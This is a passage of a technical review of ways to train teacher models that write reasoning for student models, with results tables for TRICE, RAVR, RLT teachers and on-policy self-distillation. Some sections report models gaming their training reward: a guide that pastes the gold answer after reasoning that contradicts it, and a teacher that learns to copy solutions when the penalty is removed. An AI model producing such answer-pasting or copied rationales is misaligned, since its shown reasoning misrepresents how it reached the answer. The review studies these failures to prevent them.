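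The first factor is high if a writer could have produced the rationale from the question alone. The second is high if the rationale leads to the answer. An empty remark such as "the back is not a fruit" may be easy to produce, but it doesn't support any answer. A solution that gives "36" in its first line makes the answer certain, but a student who had only the question could not have known to write that line.

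Teachers differ in which condition they fail to meet. Wang and colleagues had good reason to put more weight on the second factor, because fewer than half of GPT-NeoX's greedy rationales supported their answers. A modern reasoning model such as Qwen3-8B usually reaches the answer in its prompt easily, but it tends to write text that would be improbable without that answer. Strengthening the answer's influence would probably make this worse.

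The effect also depends on the task. The strawberry question needs only one relevant fact, which a student could think of unaided, so a contrast that brings up manual labour lowers the first factor only slightly. In a competition problem, each step has to follow from earlier ones. If a word depends on the answer before the derivation has reached it, the student can only learn to guess that word.

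For long derivations, it also matters when the text reveals the answer. If a solution raises the answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.99, the total gain in log probability is log 99, or 4.6, whether it comes from twenty small steps or one unexplained leap. Contrastive decoding and probabilistic anchoring both depend on that total, so they cannot distinguish the two. Peng and colleagues' measurements show that a lower total does not guarantee later disclosure. By the end, rationales with skeletons had revealed less about the reply than neutral ones (0.111 against 0.141 bits per token of the reply), but a tenth of the way through they had revealed about twice as much (0.035 against 0.018).

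Some pipelines look for reasoning that is strongly connected to the answer but was written without seeing it. In *Context-CoT* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), teachers answer questions about long documents without seeing the reference answer or the marking criteria. A separate model checks each attempt, and if it fails, the teacher is shown one criterion it missed and tries again. The criteria can give away part of the answer, so the pipeline reveals them one at a time. Among the attempts that pass, it favors reasoning that makes the reference answer more predictable for the student and in which no step is much harder to predict than the others. *CRAFT* (2026), a method for explaining decisions in mobile networks, tests the connection between reasoning and answer more simply, by keeping a rationale only if the label can be recovered from it together with the input.

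This kind of selection rule can safely reward dependence only when the first condition already holds. If the teacher was given the answer, a rationale can pass the test by restating it. Before choosing a remedy, developers could identify the problem by scoring a sample of the teacher's rationales twice with a model given only the question. If the answer remains hard to predict even with the rationales, a contrast may help. If the answer is easy to predict but the rationales contain steps that are very unlikely given the question, the teacher needs a looser connection to the answer.

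## Training the teacher to write what the student could have worked out

The remedies described so far change the teacher's instructions or sort its finished text. Researchers can also train the teacher with a reward for good rationales, but to do this they must define what makes a rationale good.

Statistics offers one. A dataset records questions and answers but not the reasoning between them, so the rationale is a hidden variable. A model's chance of giving the gold answer is then an average over every rationale it might write:

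P(a | q) = Σᵣ P(r | q) · P(a | q, r)

Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, set out to raise this chance directly. If the rationale settles the answer, the gradient of its logarithm is

∇ log P(a | q) = Σᵣ P(r | q, a) · ∇ log P(r | q)

Each update should therefore raise the probability of rationales given the question alone, weighting each rationale r by P(r | q, a). As in the first section, this distribution is proportional to P(r | q) · P(a | q, r). We can sample from it by having the teacher answer without seeing the correct answer and keeping only the rationales that lead to it, because the teacher writes r with probability P(r | q) and the filter keeps it with probability P(a | q, r).

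This result applies to a model that learns from its own rationales. When the teacher and student are different models, the formula should use the student's probabilities, because the student has to write the rationale from the question alone.

### An example with three types of rationale

Suppose a teacher writes three types of rationale for a question without seeing the gold answer. One type, a restatement, gives the gold answer without reasons, which here means the teacher guessed it by luck.

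| Type | Share of blind samples | Chance of the gold answer | Product | Share under P(r given q, a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound derivation | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.285 | 71% |
| Restatement | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.050 | 12% |
| Faulty derivation | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | 16% |

The products add up to 0.40, so the filter keeps about 400 of every 1,000 samples, and 285 of those are sound.

Suppose the teacher has the answer in its prompt and merely restates it in half of its rationales. Even if the other half has the right proportion of sound to faulty derivations, only 41 percent of all the rationales are sound and 9 percent are faulty. Restatements are four times as common as they should be, and the correctness filter cannot remove them because they end in the gold answer.

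In principle, a pipeline could correct the shares by weighting each rationale by its proper probability divided by the teacher's probability of writing it. Each restatement would then count for 0.25 and each of the other rationales for 1.75. In practice, these weights vary enormously because they are ratios of probabilities for long texts.

The correct distribution also does not guarantee good explanations, because it raises the share of restatements from 5 to 12 percent and keeps some faulty derivations that reach the right answer by luck.

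### TRICE

Phan and colleagues' method, TRICE, approximates the correct distribution without showing the answer during the main training. It stores one rationale per training question and repeats three steps:

1. The model attempts a batch of questions blind.
2. If a new rationale ends in the gold answer, it replaces the stored one. Otherwise the stored one stays.
3. Training makes the stored rationales more probable, leaving out questions that have no correct one yet.

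A refinement also makes new wrong attempts less probable, and it gives them more weight as the model becomes more accurate.

The stored rationales keep hard questions in training. In the reward gradient behind STaR, each question's contribution is multiplied by P(a | q), the model's probability of answering it correctly. A question the model solves 2 percent of the time therefore has a twenty-fifth the weight of one it solves half the time. TRICE optimises the logarithm of this probability, which removes the factor. By the end of training, TRICE had found a correct rationale for 98.8 percent of the GSM8K training questions, compared with 80.2 percent for STaR.

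Phan and colleagues tested the method on PaLM 2-M, a medium-sized Google model. They trained only a set of vectors placed before the prompt. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K and on the 27 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard.

| Training | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 70.4 | 19.4 |
| Human-written rationales | – | 58.6 |
| STaR | 62.0 | 53.5 |
| Blind sampling with a filter | 64.6 | 77.9 |
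| TRICE | 72.8 | 74.7 |

TRICE did best on BIG-Bench Hard, but the plain filter beat it by 3.2 points on GSM8K. Both methods aim at the same distribution, so the differences probably reflect how efficiently each uses its samples. The filter drew four rationales per question and had to use batches a quarter as large.

#### A guide that pasted in the answer

Phan and colleagues also filled their initial store for BIG-Bench Hard with rationales written with the correct answer in view. On GSM8K, this slowed training and gave worse results, so they started with rationales written without the answer, even though later attempts would have replaced most of the initial ones.

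They also trained a second model, a guide, to sample from P(r | q, a) with the answer in view, and used the weights described above to correct its output. Short rationales tended to get higher weights, and in some runs the rationales shrank to nothing. With careful tuning, the guide instead learned to write what the model without the answer would have written and then paste in the gold answer.

In one example, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raise its value by 150 percent. The guide calculated a loss of $10,000 but then gave his profit as $70,000, the correct answer. Phan and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the guide's predictions departed from the blind model's. The KL divergence is zero when two sets of predictions agree and grows as they diverge. It was 0.61 over the reasoning and about 42.5 over the final answer.

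The guide's reasoning was therefore almost entirely blind, but it was not consistent with the answer. Checking only the last line would accept every such rationale, so a teacher's reward has to depend on how the reasoning leads to the answer.

### RAVR

Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RAVR*, train one model to reason both with and without the answer, and use the first kind of reasoning to improve the second. They start from a standard result of variational inference, a family of methods for approximating distributions that are hard to sample from. For any distribution Q of rationales,

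log P(a | q) ≥ E[ log P(a | q, r) ] − KL( Q(r) ‖ P(r | q) )

where the average E is over rationales drawn from Q. The first term is high when the rationales make the gold answer likely. The second is a penalty for departing from what the model would write without the answer. The right-hand side reaches its maximum when Q is exactly P(r | q, a).

The table works out both terms for the three-type example, using natural logarithms.

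| Teacher | First term | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind, unfiltered | −1.51 | 0 | −1.51 |
| Samples from P(r given q, a) | −0.41 | 0.51 | −0.92 |
| Restates half the time | −0.24 | 1.09 | −1.33 |
| Always restates | −0.01 | 3.00 | −3.01 |

On the first term alone, the best teacher is the one that always restates the answer. With the penalty, it becomes the worst.

Lin and colleagues prove that sampling from P(r | q, a) raises the average chance that a rationale leads to the gold answer. In the example, it rises from 0.40 to 0.82. But the teacher that restates the answer half the time reaches 0.89, so a high average does not mean that the reasoning is good. The proof also covers only the exact distribution, not what a prompted model writes.

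#### How the training works

The answer-shown prompt asks for a first-person monologue that reads as if the writer were solving the problem for the first time, and forbids any hint of having seen the answer. The reward for a monologue is

R(r) = max( 0, log P(a | q, r) − average of log P(a | q, r′) )

where the r′ are the model's blind attempts at the same question. Only a monologue that beats the blind average earns anything. The training multiplies the KL penalty by the same R, so monologues that help more also pull harder on the blind reasoning. The model goes on practising blind reasoning throughout.

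To show that seeing the answer helps, Lin and colleagues collected 50 questions that Qwen3-1.7B had failed in eight attempts and then gave it the answers. GPT-5 judged that in more than half the cases, the model's reasoning was correct and showed no sign that it knew the answer.

An example from Lin and colleagues shows how much such a judgment can miss. The question asks which renewable energy source has the highest capacity factor (actual output as a share of the maximum), and the gold answer is geothermal. Without seeing the answer, the model put hydroelectric plants at 80 to 90 percent and geothermal plants at 50 to 60. When it saw the answer, it put hydroelectric at 40 to 60 and geothermal above 60 to 70. The new figures fit the answer better, and Lin and colleagues consider them more accurate, but the monologue gives no source for them. A student might learn a useful fact about geothermal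 plants from this text, but not how to work it out.

#### Results

Lin and colleagues compared RAVR with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that samples several attempts at a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They also tested DAPO, a variant that filters out questions unsuitable for training. All the models started from Qwen3-1.7B. The table gives averages over six science, general-knowledge and mathematics benchmarks.

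| Training data | GRPO | DAPO | RAVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrossThink-QA (questions from many subjects) | 43.5 | 42.4 | 44.8 |
| DeepMath (hard mathematics) | 43.3 | 44.3 | 45.0 |

RAVR leads the better baseline by only 1.3 and 0.8 points. Its largest single gain was on GPQA-Diamond after training on CrossThink-QA. RAVR scored 40.9 there and DAPO scored 35.4, a difference of about 11 questions out of 198.

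The ablations only partly support the theory. Removing the reward for answer-shown reasoning made RAVR worse than GRPO on both datasets. But removing the KL term, which connects answer-shown reasoning to reasoning without the answer, slightly improved some results on mathematics. Lin and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of reasoning were already similar on mathematics. The gain on mathematics may therefore come mostly from practice at explaining answers.

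### Reinforcement-Learned Teachers

Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, train a separate teacher whose only task is to explain. Its prompt contains the question followed by a full written solution, laid out as if the teacher had just written it, and the teacher continues with an explanation. The student then trains on the question, the explanation and the solution, in that order, with the explanation placed where the student's reasoning belongs.

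#### The reward

A student model reads each explanation and supplies the probabilities for the reward. Let s be the solution with tokens sₖ, and let P_T and P_S be the predictions of teacher and student. The first part measures how well the student can predict the solution after reading the explanation:

U = average of log P_S(sₖ | q, r, s₍<ₖ₎) + α · (the lowest of these values)

The second part compares teacher and student at each token of the explanation. The teacher sees the solution and the student does not:

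Dₜ = KL( P_T(· | q, s, r₍<ₜ₎) ‖ P_S(· | q, r₍<ₜ₎) )

V = average of Dₜ + α · (the highest Dₜ)

The total reward is U − λV, with α = 0.01 and λ = 3.

Used alone, U rewards explanations that restate the solution. If the explanation copies the solution, the student can predict every token easily by repeating what it has just read. V penalises copying because a student that has seen only the question would assign low probability to much of the solution. The gap that V penalises is close to the one that trajectory anchoring measures.

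Including the highest and lowest values prevents a bad step from being averaged away in a long text. Suppose an explanation of 1,000 tokens contains one leap with a divergence of 12 and otherwise matches the student's predictions. The average divergence is only 0.012, and padding the text to 2,000 tokens would halve it, but the α term adds 0.12 at either length.

*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) points out that U and V correspond to the two terms of a variational objective like the one in RAVR. The correspondence is approximate, because Cetin and colleagues average over tokens instead of summing and chose λ and α to give the parts of the reward similar sizes. An optimal teacher under this reward would therefore not sample exactly from P(r | q, a).

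#### Training and results

Cetin and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the starting point for the teacher. They trained it briefly on explanations in the new format, then with GRPO for 125 steps on just under 17,000 mathematics and programming problems. The trained teacher then generated explanations for the same problems. The 7-billion-parameter students received one explanation per problem, with no correctness filter or rewriting. For the 32-billion-parameter students, the researchers generated up to 16 explanations per problem and chose one that fitted the length limit.

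The main baseline, Bespoke, uses the same questions with reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model. Other software then cleaned up that reasoning. Another baseline, s1, uses 1,000 examples with reasoning from a Google Gemini model, and its best version also applies budget forcing, which controls how long the student reasons at test time. RLT stands for reinforcement-learned teacher.

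| Student | Examples | Source of reasoning | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | – | None (untrained) | 10.0 | 74.2 | 33.3 | 39.2 |
| 7B | 1,000 | Bespoke | 13.3 | 80.0 | 33.8 | 42.4 |
| 7B | 1,000 | RLT | 20.0 | 80.4 | 41.9 | 47.4 |
| 7B | 17,000 | Bespoke | 20.0 | 82.0 | 37.8 | 46.6 |
| 7B | 17,000 | RLT | 23.3 | 82.8 | 42.4 | 49.5 |
| 32B | 1,000 | Bespoke | 46.7 | 92.6 | 57.5 | 65.6 |
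| 32B | 1,000 | s1, budget forcing | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 | 69.8 |
| 32B | 1,000 | RLT | 60.0 | 94.0 | 60.1 | 71.4 |
| 32B | 17,000 | Bespoke | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 | 71.5 |
| 32B | 17,000 | RLT | 66.7 | 93.4 | 59.6 | 73.2 |

The students trained on RLT explanations had the highest score in every comparison, but some of the leads are tiny. With the 32B student and 17,000 examples, the lead over Bespoke is one problem on AIME, two on MATH-500 and three on GPQA-Diamond, with only one attempt per problem. The leads over Bespoke with 1,000 examples are more convincing. The results are still remarkable, because a 7B teacher did at least as well as one almost a hundred times its size, and its explanations helped a student more than four times its size.

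The trained teacher could also explain solutions to a type of problem it wasn't trained on, the countdown game, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. A student trained on these explanations did better than a model trained on the game with reinforcement learning, which solved 50.8 percent of the test problems.

#### Removing parts of the reward

Cetin and colleagues trained two more teachers with parts of the reward missing. The table gives the results for 7B students with 17,000 examples.

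| Teacher's reward | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 23.3 | 82.8 | 42.4 | 49.5 |
| Without the highest and lowest values | 23.3 | 79.0 | 40.0 | 47.4 |
| Without the penalty V | 6.7 | 63.8 | 31.8 | 34.1 |

Without V, the teacher learned to copy the solution into its explanation, and the student scored five points lower than it had at the start. Without the highest and lowest values, the explanations were full of repeated checks and almost twice as long as Bespoke's reasoning. With the full reward, they were 39 percent longer than Bespoke's.

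### Why this works when plain answer-shown generation does not

Lee and colleagues found that showing the teacher the answer lowered students' scores by up to 27 points, while Cetin and colleagues' students improved. Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflicting results.

The penalty has the best evidence, but its value is probably smaller than the ablation suggests, because the remaining reward trained the teacher to copy. A teacher without that training would copy less. A test without reinforcement learning is closer to the right comparison. Cetin and colleagues had the teacher write 16 explanations per problem before GRPO and ranked them by the full reward. They then trained one student on the top-ranked explanations, another on those ranked second, and so on. The correlation between the explanations' rank and the students' accuracy was above 0.89.

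Students trained on the best-ranked explanations gained roughly 6.7 points, about 90 percent of Bespoke's gain, compared with 10.3 points with the fully trained teacher. Ranking alone therefore seems to provide much of the benefit, and it would be far easier to add to a pipeline. But the ranking used both parts of the reward together, so this result doesn't isolate the penalty's effect.

Full solutions could also matter, because they give the teacher steps to explain rather than just a number to reach. But they aren't enough without a suitable reward. In Lee and colleagues' programming test, the student lost accuracy even though the teacher saw a complete reference program. A fragment of that program appeared in 92.1 percent of the chains, compared with 12.2 percent of the blind ones. Kim and colleagues' students also lost accuracy when the teacher had a full solution with its reasoning.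 *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that expert solutions similarly harm a model that imitates them directly, because they skip steps and read unlike its own reasoning. In its method, the student instead expands each solution into a detailed chain of its own, using the original as a reference.

Full solutions may still make Cetin and colleagues' reward harder to exploit. Suppose a 3,000-token explanation would leave the student with a one-in-ten chance of predicting the final answer. If the teacher states the answer in the first line, where the student would have given it one chance in a thousand, the penalty rises by at most about 0.21. If the target is only the answer, a single token, U rises by about 2.3, so stating the answer early raises the reward. If that token is one of 300 in a full solution, U rises by no more than about 0.03, so stating it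 early lowers the reward. Cetin and colleagues did not train a teacher on bare answers, so this is a prediction. RAVR made progress with bare answers, but it also trained on blind attempts.

The two studies also used different students and baselines. Lee and colleagues trained reasoning models, most of which already solved the large majority of MATH-500 problems and had good reasoning habits that training could damage. Cetin and colleagues trained ordinary instruction-following models, which had more to gain from almost any long reasoning. Lee and colleagues compared answer-shown chains with blind chains from the same teacher, while Cetin and colleagues mainly compared RLT explanations with blind reasoning from other models. So an RLT explanation can be better than R1's reasoning for a particular student and still be worse than a blind solution from an equally skilled teacher.

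The closest equivalent to a blind teacher of the same size is a Qwen 7B model that Cetin and colleagues trained with ordinary reinforcement learning to solve problems. They used its reasoning to prepare a student for its own reinforcement learning, after which the student averaged 38.6 percent, or 43.9 percent if GPT-4.1-mini first cleaned up the reasoning. A student prepared with RLT explanations averaged 50.5 percent. However, the RLT had an advantage because its preliminary training used R1's reasoning from the Bespoke dataset.

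R1 also influenced the reward. The student that scored the explanations was a published Bespoke model that had already trained on R1's reasoning for the same questions. The penalty therefore kept the teacher close to a model that imitates R1, a strong reasoner that works without seeing the answer, rather than to an untrained student. Cetin and colleagues report that another student, trained on only 1,000 examples, gave similar rewards, but they do not test one with no such training. They print both texts in full for only one problem, about double-sided printing, and there the RLT's explanation matches R1's reasoning almost word for word. This could be a mistake in preparing the paper, or the teacher may have memorised some of R1's text.

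Nobody has yet tested these explanations against each other in one experiment. One teacher would have to write chains for the same problems and the same student under three conditions: without seeing the answer, with the answer shown, and after training with the reward. Repeating the reward-trained condition with bare answers, and again without the preliminary training on R1's reasoning, would show how much each factor contributes.

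## Teachers that see the answer and score the student's own reasoning

A student trained on a teacher's text has to imitate sentences it might never have written itself. On-policy self-distillation (OPSD) avoids this by letting the student write and using the teacher only for its predictions. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, start with two copies of one model, a student that they train and a teacher that they freeze. A training step goes as follows:

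1. The student receives the question q and writes an attempt r̂ of up to 1,024 tokens, whether or not it has finished by then.
2. The teacher's prompt contains the question, a worked solution s, and a request to solve the problem in its own way. The pipeline places the student's attempt after this prompt, as if the teacher had written it.
3. At each position in the attempt, both copies predict the next token. The teacher writes nothing.
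4. An update moves the student's predictions toward the teacher's.

For an attempt of N tokens, the loss is

L = (1/N) Σₙ KL( P_T(· | q, s, r̂₍<ₙ₎) ‖ P_S(· | q, r̂₍<ₙ₎) )

The penalty in Cetin and colleagues' reward has the same form, but there training moves the teacher toward the student. Here is one position with invented probabilities and only three candidate tokens:

| Next token | Student | Teacher | Effect of the update |
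|---|---|---|---|
| "so" | 0.50 | 0.55 | Slightly more probable |
| "therefore" | 0.20 | 0.40 | More probable |
| "wait" | 0.30 | 0.05 | Less probable |

The divergence at this position is 0.24. Zhao and colleagues found that stylistic words like these often had larger divergences than numbers and operators, so they cap how much any one token can add to the loss. Without the cap, training became unstable and accuracy fell.

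### What changes and what stays the same

The student trains on the kind of text it will produce at test time, including mistakes, instead of on lines that only someone with the answer could have written. It also gets feedback on every token of a failed attempt, whereas STaR would discard the attempt.

However, the teacher's predictions still depend on the answer, and the student can match some of them only by guessing. A student that can't see the solution minimises the loss by predicting the average of the teacher's predictions over all the solutions that might go with the text so far. If the model's probabilities were coherent and its expectations about solutions were right, this average would be

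Σₛ P(s | q, r̂₍<ₙ₎) · P(t | q, s, r̂₍<ₙ₎) = P(t | q, r̂₍<ₙ₎)

which is what the student predicted to begin with. Useful learning therefore has to come from solutions that the model did not expect. But a solution in the prompt can also change the teacher's style or confidence, and the student learns these changes too.

### The original gains

Zhao and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 on up to 30,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions. The table gives average accuracy over 12 attempts per problem on the AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 mathematics competitions.

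| Training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1 | 61.2 | 61.8 |
| Imitating the solutions | 35.8 | 58.6 | 59.8 |
| GRPO, best checkpoints | 37.7 | 62.7 | 64.0 |
| OPSD, after 100 steps | 42.5 | 61.4 | 63.4 |
| OPSD, best checkpoints | 43.4 | 63.6 | 64.8 |

The best-checkpoint rows make both methods look better than they are, because they can combine different checkpoints for different competitions. After 100 steps, OPSD had gained 5.4 points on the smallest model, 0.2 on the middle one and 1.6 on the largest. It also took little compute, since it needed one short attempt per problem, while GRPO used eight of up to 16,000 tokens each.

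The teacher had two advantages over the student, the solution and Qwen3's thinking mode. In this mode, the model writes a long block of exploratory reasoning before its reply. With thinking off, it replies directly, though it may still show some steps. Zhao and colleagues had the student write its attempts with thinking off and the teacher score them with thinking on, then tested the student with thinking on. The gains could therefore come from the solution or from the difference in mode.

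### Taking the solution away

Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, separated these by repeating the training with the same combination of modes but no solution in the teacher's prompt. They tested the students on four competitions with thinking turned on.

| Model | Untrained | Teacher with solution | Teacher without solution |
|---|---|---|---|
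| Qwen3-1.7B | 34.0 | 40.8 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.3 | 63.0 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.1 | 64.8 | 64.3 |

Only the smallest model gained much, and it gained just as much without the solution. The solution may have helped the 4B model, but a difference of 2.1 points in a single training run is weak evidence.

Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, ran a larger version of this comparison, with three training seeds and five competitions. Again, the teacher scored with thinking on and the student wrote with thinking off. After 100 updates, they tested the students in both modes. With thinking off, students whose teacher saw only the problem outscored students whose teacher saw the solution by 1.36 points at 1.7B, 15.21 at 4B and 8.60 at 8B, though the 1.7B difference could be due to chance. With thinking on, as in the original tests, the differences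 were small and went in both directions.

So the large gaps apply to a model that must work with its thinking mode off. Such a model can learn a lot from a teacher with thinking on, since the three models in Li and colleagues' tests averaged 15.8 percent before training with thinking off and 53.5 percent with it on. Qiu and Agarwal call the effect "reasoning arbitrage", because training transfers some of the model's behaviour in its stronger mode to its weaker one. Giving the teacher the solution evidently hindered this transfer, but not at first. After 20 updates, the teacher with the solution was still producing better students, by 1.0 to 1.9 points.

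### Answers, right and wrong

In their other experiments, Li and colleagues kept the teacher and student in the same mode, so the only difference between the two was the teacher's prompt. The table shows the average change in accuracy for five models, which averaged 49.6 percent before training.

| In the teacher's prompt | Attempts of up to 256 tokens | Attempts of up to 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
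| Full solution | +0.9 | −1.0 |
| Another problem with its solution | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| Correct answer only | −3.7 | −5.0 |

On average, showing the teacher a worked solution to an unrelated problem did less harm than showing it the correct answer to the problem being solved, but the results varied widely between models. With the longer attempts, teachers that saw only the answer raised Qwen3-1.7B's score by 1.1 points and lowered that of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model from another family, by 5.9.

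Whether the teacher saw a right or wrong answer made little difference. In a further test on problems with whole-number answers, Qwen3-1.7B scored 39.9 percent when its teacher was shown correct answers and 42.2 or 40.8 percent when its teacher was shown wrong ones, depending on how Li and colleagues chose them. OLMo-3-7B-Think scored 57.4 percent with correct answers and 58.9 or 56.9 percent with wrong ones. If the teacher's knowledge of the answer had guided these students, they should have scored much lower with wrong answers.

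This is compatible with the probe in which Ma and colleagues planted wrong answers and the teacher usually argued for them, because that teacher wrote its own text. A scoring teacher has to follow the student's text, which leaves less room for the answer to change anything. The scoring teacher's most probable token matched the student's at 98.0 percent of positions when the prompt contained the answer, compared with 93.3 percent when it contained a full solution. It is unclear why the smaller change did more damage. Li and colleagues found that, in general, the size of the teacher's signal did not predict how a student would turn out.

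### A teacher that no longer hesitates

One proposed cause is the loss of hesitation that Kim and colleagues found with written solutions. Here the informed teacher gives a low probability to words like "wait", so the student learns to stop using them. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) found that the method lowered the accuracy of five thinking models by up to 17 percent of its original value, with larger drops when the teacher had more information. *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a critical review by Robert and Qader (2026), reports from the same work that seeing the solution lowered the share of points at which the reasoning could change direction. It also reports that the information that harmed thinking models helped ordinary instruction-tuned models, which have less of a habit of exploring to lose.

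Kaur and colleagues also found that teachers given only the final answer barely changed the student's performance, which is hard to reconcile with the losses of 3.7 to 5.0 points reported above.

Students reconsidering their work less also doesn't fully explain the drop in accuracy. When Li and colleagues trained thinking students with thinking teachers that saw the solution, accuracy fell by 2.8 points, but the students' outputs became 18 percent longer. If the students had only stopped reconsidering their work, their outputs should have become shorter.

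### A teacher that cannot find the mistake

Another explanation is that the teacher doesn't detect where the student went wrong. Qiu and Agarwal first confirmed that their teachers could use a solution by cutting off student attempts just after an error and having the teacher continue. With the solution in its prompt, the teacher recovered in 74.5 to 88.5 percent of cases, depending on its size, compared with 48.5 to 66.0 percent without it. They then gave the teacher partial attempts and asked whether each was correct so far. Even with the solution, it identified only 13.0 to 25.5 percent of those that contained an error. It could apparently reach the right answer from a flawed attempt without detecting the error, perhaps by switching to the solution it had been given.

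Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, looked for the mistakes in the scores themselves. Other models marked the faulty sentences in wrong attempts at logic puzzles and mathematics problems. For each attempt, Maniparambil and colleagues measured how much the solution changed the teacher's predictions just after the first error, and compared this with the change after correct sentences:

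Z = (change after the error − average change after correct sentences) / standard deviation of the latter

To remove the effect of having just any solution in the prompt, they subtracted the change caused by a solution to a different problem. Z should be clearly positive if the teacher reacts to the error, but it was close to zero when the teacher had the solution in its prompt. When averaged over a whole attempt, the scores did not even distinguish correct attempts from incorrect ones at the same problem.

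They argue that finding an error takes reasoning, which a teacher cannot do if it only predicts the next token of someone else's text. As a remedy, a model first writes a critique that quotes each faulty sentence and explains the fault. The teacher then scores the attempt with the critique in its prompt instead of the solution. These are the values of Z for the hardest mathematics problems:

| Student and teacher | Solution | Critique by the same model | Critique by GPT-5.2 |
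|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | −0.01 | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| OLMo-3-32B-Think | 0.15 | 0.40 | 1.20 |

The critiques also restored words of hesitation where they were useful. On the logic puzzles, a word such as "Wait" or "But" was the teacher's top prediction at 23.9 percent of positions after an error when it was given GPT-5.2's critique, compared with 4.9 percent when it was given the solution.

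Most of the improvement depends on GPT-5.2, though, and with a much stronger critic the model is no longer teaching itself. Qwen3-1.7B's own critiques came within five sentences of a marked error in only about a fifth of the wrong attempts, compared with roughly 60 percent for GPT-5.2. This agrees with Qiu and Agarwal's finding that small models are bad at recognising errors even when asked directly.

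### Structured guidance in place of the solution

*Is More Privileged Information Better?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the loss but changes what the teacher reads. Before training, a 35-billion-parameter model converts each solution into a description with four parts: what the problem gives, what counts as reaching the goal, which constraints apply, and a sequence of steps. Each step names an operation, the conditions for using it, the change it makes and the resulting state. The description in the paper's printed example leaves out the final answer. These descriptions resemble the skeletons that Peng and colleagues used, but the teacher uses them to score reasoning rather than to write it.

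The accuracy columns below use the best checkpoint for each of three competitions. The last column uses one checkpoint per method for all three.

| Model | Untrained | Full solution | Structured guidance | Advantage of guidance, one checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.7 | 41.1 | 43.1 | −0.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.8 | 61.7 | 64.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.3 | 63.6 | 65.4 | +0.7 |

The advantage of about two points disappears, on average, when a single checkpoint is used for every competition. The last column is the better guide to the method's value, because a user would have to pick one checkpoint.

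The evidence that guidance changes what students write is clearer. After training with full solutions, 2.2 percent of outputs on held-out problems referred to a solution or hint that wasn't there, compared with 0.4 percent after training with guidance. The content of the guidance also seems to matter. With the 4B model, guidance written for a different problem brought no gain over the untrained model, and putting the steps in an incoherent order removed most of the usual gain.

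### A teacher that learned the task beforehand

Ma and colleagues remove the answer from the teacher's input. They place 400 trainable vectors, called a soft prompt, before the question. The vectors occupy the positions of ordinary tokens but don't correspond to words. They train the vectors on examples from one task to make the model better at it, keeping the model's own weights frozen. The model with its soft prompt then serves as the teacher and scores the student's attempts without seeing the answer to the current question. In the multi-task version, one student learns from four such teachers, one per task. The finished student uses no soft prompt.

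The student in the main experiment was Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

| Training | Science | Tool use | Biology | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3 | 7.2 | 32.0 | 16.4 | 21.2 |
| Teacher sees the gold answer | 30.3 | 9.3 | 30.0 | 20.6 | 22.6 |
| Soft-prompt teacher, one task | 51.0 | 51.5 | 62.0 | 51.0 | 53.9 |
| Soft-prompt teachers, four tasks | 55.3 | 48.4 | 54.0 | 67.2 | 56.2 |

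The soft-prompt teacher was trained on a full set of worked examples, while the other teacher was a base model with no further training and a short answer added to its prompt, so the gap of more than 30 points does not measure the harm of showing the answer. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples averaged 49.2 percent, so most of the gain was available from the examples alone. For biology and tool use, those examples contained reasoning that a larger model had written with the gold answer in view, so the answer still influenced the soft-prompt teacher through its training.

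Results on a second model, Phi-4-mini-instruct, were more mixed. The untrained model averaged 39.3 percent, the student of a gold-answer teacher 42.4, and the student of a one-task soft-prompt teacher 49.6. The student of a four-task soft-prompt teacher reached 56.4, matching ordinary fine-tuning. In mathematics, the gold-answer teacher produced a slightly better student than either soft-prompt teacher did, at 62.0 percent against 61.4 and 59.2. Soft prompts had the largest advantage where the model lacked knowledge of the task, as in biology.

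### Where solutions and feedback help

Full solutions do help some students, especially when the attempts are short. With a limit of 256 tokens, Li and colleagues measured gains of 4.1 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 3.4 for the instruction-tuned OLMo-3-7B, but the thinking version of OLMo lost 2.7 points. Teacher and student disagree most near the start of an attempt, so short attempts capture much of the useful signal. The method also uses far less compute than reinforcement learning. Fifty steps on Qwen3-1.7B took 0.66 GPU-hours and brought it to 38.0 percent, while GRPO took 114 GPU-hours to reach 37.1 percent. GRPO did better on the two larger models.

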